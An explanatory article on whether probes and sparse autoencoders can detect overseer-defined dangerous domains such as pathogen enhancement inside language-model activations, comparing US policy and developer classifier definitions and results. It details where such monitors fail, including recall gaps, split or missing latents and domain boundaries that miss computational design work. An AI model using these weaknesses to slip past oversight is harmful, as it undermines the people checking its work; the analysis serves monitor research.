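# Whether a neural network's topic categories match the domains overseers watch

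## How subject matter is read from a network's activations

A large language model is a neural network that processes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. For each token, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers before it produces any output, and researchers can read some of a text's subject matter from those numbers. Overseers (the developers, evaluators or officials who watch a model in use) would like to detect dangerous subjects this way. A monitored domain is a subject category that people have defined and want to detect, such as "pathogen enhancement", which means making disease-causing organisms more harmful.

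A monitor of this kind can show that a model is working on biology, but that alone is little help to an overseer, because biology includes photosynthesis homework, hospital notes and vaccine trials. The overseer wants to detect a narrower topic, such as pathogen enhancement, and whether the monitor can do this depends on how the network sorts its material. The network may have a category close to that topic, or it may sort by organism, laboratory technique, vocabulary or legal status, so that the overseer's category is spread across several of the network's.

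Overseers examine a network's internals because its outputs are becoming less informative. Monitors typically review an AI agent's actions and the reasoning text it writes while planning them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that several of the properties this review depends on are weakening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) likewise predicts that written reasoning will become harder to monitor as models grow more capable. Jordan Taylor, a researcher at UK AISI, calls methods that examine internals a promising backstop but still too immature to make up for losses elsewhere, although developers have started to use the simplest of them in production.

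### Features as directions

An activation is the list of numbers a network computes at one layer for one token. A list of $d$ numbers is a point in $d$-dimensional space. Reading subject matter from one entry at a time mostly fails, because a single entry tends to respond to several unrelated things rather than only to viruses or only to tennis.

Researchers therefore look for directions in the space instead. A feature is a property of the input that the network itself represents, and the linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that each feature has its own direction, so that an activation $x$ is a weighted sum:

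$$x = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_M a_M$$

Here $a_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $z_i$ measures how strongly that feature is present. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) illustrates the sum with a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal for the Wimbledon title. The headline's activation should contain separate terms for tennis, each player, a championship match, an event in England and a lopsided win. Nearly all the other terms are zero, because any one text involves only a few of the things a network can represent.

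Every method below relies on the linear representation hypothesis, so it matters how far the hypothesis holds. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, on which all features are directions, from a weak one, on which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version, since some models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a spiral. The weak version survives partly because it is hard to refute, as any failure can be blamed on choosing the wrong feature. Lee and colleagues conclude that such claims are meaningful only for a specified model, layer, feature and set of test texts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar practical conclusion, that the strong claim is almost certainly false but directions approximate some human-interpretable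 features well enough to be useful. A good "sentiment" direction in one model therefore doesn't establish that a "pathogen enhancement" direction exists in another.

### More features than dimensions

The number of features $M$ must be far larger than $d$, because an activation has only thousands of entries and a model that can discuss tennis, virology and tax law needs many more categories than that. The proposed solution is superposition, in which the network fits more feature directions than it has dimensions by letting them overlap slightly.

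The price is interference. Suppose every direction has length one and someone measures feature $i$ by projecting the activation onto $a_i$. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes out the result:

$$\langle a_i, x\rangle = z_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \langle a_i, a_j\rangle\, z_j$$

The first term is the strength of the feature being measured, and the sum is cross-talk from the other features present. For example, suppose five features are represented in two dimensions by directions spaced evenly around a circle. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by about 0.31. If a text lacks a feature but contains both of its neighbours at strength 1, the projection onto that feature's direction is still about 0.62, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would raise a false alarm.

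Sparsity makes the cross-talk tolerable, because most of the cross-talk terms are zero when only a few features are present at once. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove that for $m$ features, of which at most $k$ are present at a time, on the order of $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough to read every feature by a simple projection, up to a small error. So with $k$ fixed, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Their lower bound is close to $k^2 \log m$, so the $k^2$ factor is nearly unavoidable for projections, though non-linear decoding needs only about $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions.

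Zhao argues that rare features are the likeliest to share directions with other features, because they are seldom active at the same time as the others and so sharing causes little interference. Text on pathogen enhancement is presumably rare in training data, so a subject that overseers want to watch may lack a clean direction. Training gives a subject a clean direction when that helps to predict text, regardless of how dangerous the subject is.

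### Probes

One way to read a topic is to start with a human label and train a probe, which is a simple classifier. Researchers collect texts that belong to the category and texts that do not, run them through the network, and train the probe to tell the two sets apart by their activations. A linear probe consists of a direction $b$ and a threshold. It computes $\langle b, x\rangle$ for an activation vector $x$ and flags the text if the result exceeds the threshold.

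A probe's direction need not match the direction of the feature it measures. Garg and colleagues give an example in which the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap. A probe perpendicular to "happy" still reads "cat" without error, because other features don't affect its output, whatever angle they make with the one it measures.

How accurately a probe can read a network's activations depends heavily on the labels it is trained to predict. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues on a small network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black discs from white ones were right only 62 to 75% of the time, while probes trained to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's reached 99%. An auditor who had tested only for colour, the category a human spectator would pick, might have wrongly concluded that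 the network kept no clean record of the board.

A successful probe shows only that the activation contains the information and that a linear boundary can extract it. Testing whether later layers use that information requires changing the activation along the probe's direction and checking whether the output changes to match. Decodability may be enough for an alarm, but it doesn't establish that the network has the overseer's category as one of its own, because a probe can combine several features that the network keeps separate.

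### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without labels. It is a small separate network that researchers train to rebuild activations from a few active units out of a large set. Each unit is a latent, and the number of latents is the dictionary size. In the notation of Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, lightly simplified, an encoder turns the activation $x$ into a list of latent values $f$, and a decoder turns the list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

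$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either off or positive. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one latent's direction, and the output is a sum of those directions weighted by $f$, the same shape as the sum in the linear representation hypothesis. Training minimises

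$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

with the decoder directions held at length one. The squared term is the reconstruction error, and it rewards keeping whatever was in the activation. The other term is the sparsity penalty, and it rewards doing so with little total latent activity, which in practice means few active latents. The average number active on an input is the L0. Raising $\lambda$ lowers the L0 and makes the reconstruction worse.

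Zhao explains that without the penalty, no single latent would have a stable meaning, because a dense code can be rotated into another dense code that reconstructs equally well. The penalty rules out most of these rotations, but the loss still cannot separate two features that always occur together in the training texts.

A case with three latents shows what the loss does. Let activations have two entries, with influenza along the first and vaccination along the second. A text on flu vaccines has both features at strength 2, so $x = (2, 2)$. The SAE has a latent pointing along each axis and one pointing diagonally between them. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and the biases in the decoder at zero, it could encode the text in these ways:

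| Active latents | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first axis at 2 | (2, 0) | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| both axes at 2 | (2, 2) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| diagonal at 2.83 | (2, 2) | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Dropping vaccination results in a high loss. Of the two encodings that keep everything, the one with the diagonal latent has the lower loss, even though the network in this example has no separate feature for flu vaccines. Trained values would be slightly lower than those in the table, because shrinking a latent a little reduces the penalty more than it increases the error. Leask and colleagues make the same point with colours and shapes, showing that an SAE with enough room may learn "blue square" as a single latent rather than learning "blue" and "square" separately.

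An encoder can produce this result. If the first-axis latent has weights $(1, -1)$ and no bias, it outputs 2 on a text about influenza alone, where $x = (2, 0)$, and 0 on the flu-vaccine text.

### Feature, latent and label

So the latent that normally fires for influenza can stay silent on a text about influenza, even when the network's influenza feature is present at full strength. A linear probe with direction $(1, 0)$ would have read 2 on both texts. The latent is part of the SAE, a separate tool trained afterwards with its own loss, and a person or another model labeled it "influenza" after looking at texts that made it fire.

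The literature often blurs the distinction between a model's features and an SAE's latents. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) call the units of their SAEs "features" throughout *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which can lead readers to think they have seen the model's own categories. The latents are closer to a list of candidates. A latent may match a feature, merge two of them, or cover only part of one. In feature splitting, several narrow latents in a larger dictionary replace a broad one, and in feature absorption, a narrow latent keeps a broad one from activating on some of its cases. A feature may also have no latent. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized Anthropic model of the time, had between one million and 34 million latents, with fewer than 300 active on an average token, and accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.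 The latents did not capture the remainder, up to about a third, so failing to find one for pathogen enhancement does not prove that the model lacks the feature.

Researchers usually label a latent by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly and describing what they have in common, so the label may not fit weaker activations. Templeton and colleagues chose a few latents and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score how well about a thousand activations of each matched the latent's proposed description. The descriptions fitted strong activations very well and weak ones less well. For example, a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, and one for transit infrastructure, which covered trains, ferries and tunnels, fired weakly on instructions about which through-holes to use for particular mechanical parts. The team also found latents for dangerous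 content, including the production of biological weapons, but warned against inferring much from their existence alone.

### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a latent or a probe tracks a domain. Precision is the share of flagged cases that belong to the domain, and recall is the share of the domain's cases that are flagged.

Suppose an overseer has 1,000 conversations, of which 20 concern pathogen enhancement. A latent labelled "infectious disease" fires on 90 of them, including 18 of the 20. Its precision is 18/90, or 20%, and its recall is 18/20, or 90%. A latent labelled "viral mutation" fires on only 10, of which 9 concern pathogen enhancement, so its precision is 90% and its recall is 45%. Researchers often combine precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one score, F1, which is $2PR/(P+R)$. Peng and colleagues use it to decide whether a latent has recovered a feature.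 The broad latent scores 0.33 and the narrow one 0.60. Yet an overseer with enough staff to read 90 conversations would be right to choose the broad latent, because it misses 2 of the 20 relevant conversations and the narrow one misses 11.

Precision also depends on how common the domain is. If the same 20 conversations were among 100,000, and the broad latent fired on other material at the same rate as before, it would produce more than 7,000 false alarms. Its precision would drop to about 0.25%, while its recall would still be 90%.

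The published evidence on latents covers precision better than recall. Templeton and colleagues could measure precision, which they call specificity, by scoring the texts that activated a latent for whether the concept was present. They had more difficulty rigorously measuring recall, or how reliably the latent fires when the concept is present, which they call sensitivity. The texts that activate a latent don't include the ones it missed. To count those, someone has to decide which texts belong to the domain and collect them without consulting the latent first.

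## How overseers define the domains they watch

Counting a monitor's misses requires a rule for deciding which texts belong to the domain. The rule is easy to apply for biology, because vocabulary is nearly enough to identify the texts. A text full of cells, proteins and viruses is about biology, whatever else it covers. The rule is harder to apply for pathogen enhancement, because most of the vocabulary also appears in vaccine research, hospital guidance and journalism. A text belongs to that domain only because it combines several facts.

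### The parts of a domain

"Pathogen enhancement" has at least five parts. The first three are an organism that can cause disease, an operation that alters the organism rather than just observing it, and a change in some property that makes it more dangerous, such as how easily it spreads. The fourth is specificity, which is how much practical detail the text contains, from a passing mention to full instructions. The fifth is purpose, which is what the people involved want the result for.

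A text that lacks one part of the definition can look very similar to one that has them all. Engineering baker's yeast to tolerate heat involves an operation and a changed property, but no pathogen. A hospital that tracks resistant bacteria deals with a dangerous organism and a harmful property, but doesn't alter the bacteria. Scientists who weaken a virus for a vaccine do alter a pathogen, but they make it less harmful. A newspaper article about an enhancement experiment can mention the organism, the operation and the property without helping anyone repeat the work. Purpose is hard to judge from the text, because a laboratory hoping to anticipate a natural outbreak could write the same page as one hoping to start an outbreak.

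An experiment in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) shows how much easier the broad subject is to identify. The researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, to label 200 prompts by subject and ignore whether each request was safe, so a question about why some reactions are dangerous counted as chemistry. They then compared its labels with the most common choice among six human raters. Of the 49 scored prompts that the raters had placed under chemistry and biology, the model placed 48 there too, along with 7 others, giving it a recall of 98% and a precision of 87%.

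### The official US definition

Governments have had to define something close to pathogen enhancement to regulate it. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property, and the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 20, 2026) contains the current American definition of the dangerous kind. An executive order called for the policy in May 2025, and the magazine Reason (2025) reported that September that the White House had missed its own deadline. The policy replaces one from 2024 on dual-use research and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential.

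Research falls under the definition if it meets three tests. It must involve a biological agent. It must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes. And it must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an uncontrolled outbreak or serious losses in agriculture. The seven outcomes are:

- making the agent's effects more harmful;
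- disrupting immunity to it, or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
- making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect;
- increasing its stability, its transmissibility or the ease of spreading it;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making a host population more susceptible to it;
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The organism part of the definition rules out very little. A biological agent can be any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that can harm people, animals or plants, or even spoil food and equipment. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier frameworks relied on a limited list of regulated pathogens, while the new one looks at the potential consequences of the research. This makes monitoring harder, because software can search a text for the names on a list, but applying the new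 definition requires predicting an experiment's consequences. Even the wider category of "potential" dangerous research depends on whether experts would expect an outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", and it excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

Federal agencies may not fund dangerous gain-of-function research, but they may fund research that might fall into that category after an independent body has reviewed it. The lead scientist makes a written declaration, a committee at the institution helps assess the risks and benefits, and the funding agency checks the declaration. The independent reviewers then have about 90 days to make a recommendation. A monitor inside an AI product has to make a similar judgement within seconds, usually from much less information.

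The legal category also excludes work that an AI overseer might want to watch. The policy exempts purely computational research unless it involves a foreign entity of concern or the proposal includes plans to make or modify the resulting agent. A monitor that copied this boundary would miss design work done only on a computer, which is the part an AI system can do by itself.

Agencies have also not settled how to apply the definition. In its July 28 notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the National Institutes of Health told researchers that it was still working with other agencies on implementation. Funding agencies had 120 days from the policy's issue, until November, to send guidance to research institutions, and departments have until January 2027 to issue their own rules. Some scientists reject the boundary itself. Infection Control Today's *Can We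 Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports that some infectious-disease and biosafety experts believe the restrictions could weaken preparation for outbreaks. The timing also matters when looking for the category inside a network, because a model trained before July 2026 could not have learned this definition from the policy, and agencies can change how they apply it without changing anything in the model.

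### Developers' taxonomies and tiered monitors

AI developers write their own definitions. The biological taxonomy in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) has three main categories. "Biological weaponization" covers help with activities that are unlikely to have any legitimate use. "High risk dual use biology" covers help that makes a user meaningfully more able to work with a self-replicating biological agent than they would be without the model. "Low risk dual use biology" covers general explanations that would not directly enable laboratory work.

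The high-risk category is the closest of the three to pathogen enhancement, but it differs from the American definition on every part:

| Part | US policy, July 2026 | High-risk dual-use category, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Organism | Any harmful microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin | Any self-replicating biological agent |
| Operation | Research that seeks, achieves or seriously risks a listed outcome | Design, modification, propagation, stabilisation or deployment |
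| Property changed | One of seven outcomes | None required |
| Specificity | No test, since the policy governs projects rather than texts | Help must give meaningful uplift |
| Purpose | Harmful intent not required; medical benefits count in the assessment | Beneficial work included |

Detailed help with growing an unaltered virus could fall inside OpenAI's category but outside the American one, because the virus's properties don't change. Redesigning a toxin could fall inside the American category but outside OpenAI's, because a toxin does not replicate. So a monitor's recall on one of these domains does not reliably predict its recall on the other.

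With GPT-5, OpenAI applied its taxonomy in two stages. A fast topical classifier checked whether content was related to biology, and passed it on if so. A second monitor, itself a reasoning model, then worked out which part of the taxonomy a response fell into, if any, and so whether the user could see it. OpenAI published these results:

| Monitor | Task | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topical classifier | Separate biology from other conversations | 96.0% | 73.7% |
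| Reasoning monitor | Separate weaponisation and high-uplift content from other biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The scores come from different tests, and they are lower for the narrower domain even though a much more capable system judged it. OpenAI deliberately filled the reasoning monitor's test with difficult material, including borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk biology, so the gap overstates how much harder the narrow domain would be in ordinary traffic. OpenAI also tuned both monitors for recall, accepting more false alarms. It lists "policy gray areas" among the remaining risks because experts do not fully agree on what to restrict.

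OpenAI has since made more use of information about the user. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), OpenAI trained the model to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Whether a question about a virus is acceptable can therefore depend on which account sends it. OpenAI still uses classifiers in production as a further layer of protection.

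OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a biology model for approved organisations, where information about the user matters even more. The model still refuses to help with weaponisation, but OpenAI trained it to answer sophisticated biology questions and doesn't use an automated monitor to block its answers in real time. OpenAI reviews each applicant's mission and proposed use before granting access, then looks for activity that doesn't fit the approved purpose. A monitor couldn't get any of this information from the activations on a single passage.

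Anthropic started with a broad domain, biology, and then tried to narrow it. At launch, it blocked almost all biology queries to Claude Fable 5, sending them to the less capable Opus 5 instead. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) announced a revision that reduced these transfers by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. Over several weeks, staff had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", its rules for what to block, and described benign uses in detail. They consulted experts, generated new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now mostly reach Fable 5.

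The 85% figure counts transfers avoided, so it measures neither precision nor recall. Anthropic's only statement about recall is that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research. The revised domain is smaller than biology but much broader than pathogen enhancement, and it still includes whole fields of research. Requests that Anthropic considers dual-use still go to Opus 5, including those in virology, toxicology and molecular design. Some requests that are very likely harmless go there too, because the company keeps a safety margin around the dangerous material.

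### How well people agree

A detector can only be as well defined as the labels that people use to train and test it. Lyu and Rahmani's six raters also answered yes-or-no questions about the 200 prompts, and the results make it possible to compare agreement on a text's subject with agreement on its other parts. The measure is Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - \bar P_e}{1 - \bar P_e}$$

Here $\bar P$ is the share of rater pairs who agree, averaged over the prompts, and $\bar P_e$ is the share that would agree by chance, given how often each label occurs. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

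| Label | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| Topic, from four categories | 0.83 |
| Fictional framing | 0.77 |
| Historical framing | 0.71 |
| Asks for a specific method | 0.46 |
| Asks for actionable steps | 0.45 |
| Framed as learning or research | 0.30 |

If raters answer yes half the time, chance agreement is 50% and a kappa of 0.45 corresponds to 72.5% agreement, so two raters would disagree on more than a quarter of the prompts. If only 16% of answers were yes, the same kappa would correspond to about 85% agreement, most of it on prompts where the answer was clearly no. For a rare domain, raters can therefore agree on a high percentage of prompts and still often disagree about the few that matter.

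The labels with weak agreement resemble the features that distinguish pathogen enhancement from the rest of biology. "Specific method" and "actionable steps" concern specificity, and the learning or research label roughly corresponds to stated purpose. The low score for that last label may be partly due to the study's design, since two raters had a single field for it while the other four had two fields that the researchers later combined. The prompts covered self-harm and illegal activity as well as science, and nobody labelled pathogen enhancement specifically. Biologists with a detailed rulebook might agree more often, although OpenAI's remark about grey areas suggests that expertise doesn't remove the problem.

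Human disagreement also makes a model's errors harder to interpret. Llama marked 73 of the scored prompts as asking for actionable steps, while the raters' most common answer was yes on only 30. The 73 included all 30, so Llama's recall was 100% and its precision 41%. On some of the 43 apparent false positives, a minority of raters may have also answered yes. But disagreement among raters can't fully explain the errors, because Lyu and Rahmani found that Llama matched the most common answer on 94% of the scored prompts for "specific method", where the raters agreed about equally poorly.

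### Hard cases

A history of the gain-of-function controversy contains nearly all the vocabulary of the domain. It names viruses, describes experiments and explains what the scientists changed. The American policy's definition excludes it because writing history isn't research with a biological agent. OpenAI's taxonomy would normally put it in the low-risk category because it lacks specific detail, but a chapter that reproduced an experimental method in usable detail might belong in the domain. A monitor that responds to vocabulary would treat that chapter the same as one without the method.

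A vaccine study is harder to classify because the definitions lead to different answers. Anthropic points out that researchers who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Detailed help with that work can fall into OpenAI's high-risk category, which explicitly includes vaccine development. The American policy allows researchers to develop medical countermeasures, and under it, reviewers weigh the benefits against the possible harm. But it also lists disrupting a vaccine's effectiveness among the seven outcomes, so a study that alters a virus to find out when a vaccine stops working could need review. An overseer has to choose between these answers before measuring anything, because the choice determines whether an alarm on a vaccine study counts as a success or an error.

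Grant applications raise the question of what the research is for, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes two. One proposed gain-of-function work on how chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spreads and escapes immunity. Anthropic's classifier blocked the request. Investigators were more worried because the researchers appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. The research could have served vaccine development as well as harm, and the choice of institution influenced Anthropic's judgement.

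The other application concerned orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. A customer of an unauthorised reseller drafted it with Opus 5 in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because it focused explicitly on weakening the virus, and this was correct by the test of which property is changed. Anthropic still included it among its five cases of concern, because knowing which gene helps a virus evade immunity is useful both for weakening the virus and for preserving or strengthening that ability. The direction of the planned change is therefore a less reliable guide than it first appears.

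In two more of the five cases, researchers worked on venoms and toxins, largely with therapeutic aims, and the classifier mostly let them proceed. Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential, and these researchers were studying new compounds. The people in all five cases were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. It selected the cases itself and withheld the names of institutions, so outsiders can't check its judgements. Anthropic also searched more broadly through 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

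Anthropic concludes that no classifier can both permit the benefits and prevent the harms in such technical areas, because classifiers can't reliably identify a user's intent. Even the user may not know the purpose of the work. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. An honest text from one of those researchers would have stated the wrong purpose. An overseer who wants a monitor to recognise a domain from text should probably leave purpose out of the definition, and have people assess it from accounts, institutions and longer patterns of use.

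### Four conditions for reading a domain off a model

Once an overseer has defined a domain by organism, operation, property and specificity, and labelled a collection of texts accordingly, detecting that domain in a model depends on four conditions. The overseer can't tell from a poor detection score which condition has failed, and different failures need different remedies. For example, a better tool for reading the model won't help if the model doesn't distinguish texts in the domain from other texts.

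1. The model distinguishes the domain's cases. Its activations on a plan to make a virus spread more easily must differ consistently from those on a plan to weaken the same virus, or on a news report about either. A model that registers only "virology" fails here.

2. The tool recovers that distinction. A model can represent a difference that no latent in a particular SAE follows, as in the earlier influenza example.

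3. The recovered unit, whether a latent, a group of latents or a probe, covers the whole domain, including its rare parts. If 90 of 100 cases concern viruses and 10 concern fungi, a unit that fires on every viral case and no fungal one has a recall of 90%. It would still miss every fungal case.

4. The match holds on new text. A unit that someone chose because it fitted a set of journal abstracts may fail on laboratory notes, computer code or another language. The test texts should come from sources that played no part in choosing the unit, and should include histories, vaccine studies and grant applications that resemble the domain's cases.

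## When one subject splits into several latents

An overseer who searches an SAE for one latent that covers a whole domain may instead find a dozen narrower ones, because of feature splitting. This does little harm if the narrower latents together cover the domain, because the overseer can watch them all, but it is a problem if each one mixes monitored material with other material. The overseer can't tell which has happened from the usual quality scores. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that an SAE can score well while splitting one of the network's features into several latents.

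### The first examples

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues introduced the term in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), after training SAEs of several sizes on a tiny one-layer language model. One of their examples was base64, which encodes computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64, which seemed to fire on all of it. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

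Of the three base64 latents, one fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The researchers think the digit latent exists because of how the model's text is split into tokens. Two digits in a row would normally form one token, so a single-digit token suggests that the next character is not a digit. The third latent had no obvious rule until the researchers decoded the strings that activated it most strongly and found readable text. Nobody was looking for that distinction. It helps predict the next token, but a person defining base64 would have no reason to include it.

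Mathematical and scientific writing split in a similar way. The smallest dictionary had three latents for words in technical passages. A larger one had a latent for "the" in machine learning texts, which made words such as "dataset" and "classifier" more likely to follow. It also had latents for abstract algebra and for theories of gravitation. Latents merged as well as split, so a narrow latent could come from two broad ones. In another dictionary, more than a hundred latents responded mainly to the word "the", in different contexts.

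Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return some idealised set of features, which smaller dictionaries summarise. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, gives mathematical reasons to doubt this. With enough latents, a dictionary can minimise the training loss by assigning each data point its own latent, so splitting need not stop at any natural set of categories.

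Dorrell also proves that an optimal dictionary can't contain both a "dog" latent and a separate "labrador" latent that fires only when "dog" does. Splitting "dog" into breeds avoids the conflict because the breeds exclude one another. An SAE therefore tends to break up a hierarchy even if the network has a general category, so a missing "virology" latent is weak evidence that the network has no such category.

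The proof concerns ideal solutions, which real SAEs only approximate. But when Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents in an SAE for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, none broke the rule on text like the SAE's training data. Some pairs did break it on computer code and on French and German Wikipedia, often because one latent fired only when another did. So latents that divide a subject neatly in English web pages may overlap in laboratory code.

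### San Francisco and immunology

Splitting also occurs in much larger models. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about one million, four million and 34 million latents. The smallest had one latent for San Francisco, which split into two in the middle SAE and eleven in the largest. The two larger SAEs also had new latents nearby, including a group for earthquakes that matched nothing in the smallest.

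Templeton and colleagues also mapped the latents around one for immunology, measuring closeness by the angle between the latents' directions. One cluster concerned people with weakened immune systems. Latents for particular diseases, such as colds and flu, lay on one side of it, followed by latents for immune responses and then organ systems. Latents for microscopic parts of the immune system, such as antibodies, lay on another side, followed by latents for techniques such as vaccines. Legal and social immunity formed a separate cluster, well away from the medical ones.

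The map groups latents by the patient's condition, the disease, the scale of the body part and the technique. A biologist would recognise all of these principles, but the American definition of dangerous research, which includes disrupting immunity to a biological agent, is not based on any of them. A text about disrupting immunity could plausibly activate latents for a disease, an immune response and a vaccine, each of which also fires on ordinary medicine. However, the map covers only one neighbourhood in one layer, so a closer match could exist elsewhere. It also shows only which latents have similar directions, so an overseer would still need to measure their precision and recall.

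### Counting the pieces

To count splits, researchers need a category and a label for every case. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, used the first letter of a token, which leaves no room for disagreement between raters. They studied Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, with a method called k-sparse probing, where $k$ is the number of latents a probe may use. It works as follows:

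1. Train a probe on all the latents to recognise tokens that start with a given letter, with a penalty that keeps most of its weights near zero.
2. Keep the $k$ latents with the largest weights, and train a new probe on those alone.
3. Measure the new probe's F1, and repeat for each $k$ from 1 to 15.
4. Count a split whenever one more latent raises F1 by more than 0.03.

In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, two latents matched "starts with L", one firing on lower-case "l" and the other on upper-case "L". F1 for "L" jumped when the probe could use both, while F1 for "N" stayed roughly flat after the first latent. Chanin and colleagues chose the 0.03 threshold after looking at cases like this one, where the jump was between 0.05 and 0.1. They found more splits in sparser SAEs. They don't think such splits are necessarily a problem, since both latents are easy to find and some tasks may need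 the distinction.

The threshold can hide small pieces, however. Suppose the latents never fire outside the category, so that precision is 100%. With recall $R$, the score is then

$$F_1 = \frac{2R}{1+R}$$

A latent that covers 95% of the cases has an F1 score of 0.974. Adding a latent for the other 5% raises the score to 1, but this gain of 0.026 is too small to count as a split. That hardly matters for "starts with L", but an overseer would want to know if the missing 5% were all the fungal cases of pathogen enhancement. The method can also miss very fine splitting. If 100 latents each covered an equal share of a category, going from one latent to two would raise F1 by only 0.019, and each later latent would add less. An overseer who uses this method should therefore also check recall separately for each known part of the domain.

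### Splits that cut across a domain

A split refines a human category if each narrow latent falls wholly inside or wholly outside it. For example, separate latents for upper- and lower-case "L" refine "starts with L". *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks. Anyone who wants the broad category can flag a text when any of the narrow latents fires.

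Other splits cut across the category, so each piece contains some cases that belong and some that don't. In *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, Bussmann, Pearce and Leask (2024) describe a latent for the word "talk" in GPT-2 small that split into seven when they doubled the dictionary from 24,576 latents to 49,152. One fired on "talk" as a noun, one on "talk" at the start of a sentence, one on phrases such as "let's talk about", and another on "talking" as an adjective, as in "talking point". Because these differences are grammatical, someone monitoring for plans to hold secret negotiations would find those plans scattered over several of the seven latents, mixed with a lot of casual conversation.

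Whether a split refines a category or cuts across it depends on the category as well as the SAE. For example, latents for individual viruses refine "virology" but cut across "pathogen enhancement", because each also fires on text about diagnosis, history and vaccine research.

Some broader evidence suggests that latents don't follow human categories especially closely. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) took categories from classic psychology experiments, such as birds, and grouped words by how many active latents they shared. The groups matched the human categories no better than groups based on the raw activations, and often slightly worse. This result gives no reason to expect an SAE alone to bring a model's categories closer to an overseer's, though everyday nouns may be a poor guide to technical biology.

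### A grid of organisms and activities

An invented example shows the drawback of cross-cutting latents and how an overseer can combine them. Suppose every text in a collection concerns one of three organism groups and one of three activities, and all nine combinations are equally common. The overseer wants to detect work that alters viruses or bacteria, but not work that alters yeast, which in this example is only for baking and brewing.

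| | Altering | Identifying | Storing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viruses | Monitored | Not monitored | Not monitored |
| Bacteria | Monitored | Not monitored | Not monitored |
| Yeasts | Not monitored | Not monitored | Not monitored |

Suppose also that the SAE has an accurate latent for each row and each column, but none for a single cell. The overseer could use them in three ways:

| Flag a text when | Cells flagged | Precision | Recall |
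|---|---|---|---|
| the virus or the bacteria latent fires | 6 | 33% | 100% |
| the altering latent fires | 3 | 67% | 100% |
| the altering latent fires together with the virus or the bacteria latent | 2 | 100% | 100% |

No single latent in this SAE matches the domain, but a simple rule combining latents recovers it exactly. The rule matters more when the domain is rare. If each monitored cell held 1% of the texts and each of the other seven held 14%, the organism latents would have a precision of 3.4% and the altering latent 12.5%, while the combined rule would still have 100%.

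A model may itself combine features in this way. Templeton and colleagues point out that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City, even without a feature for it.

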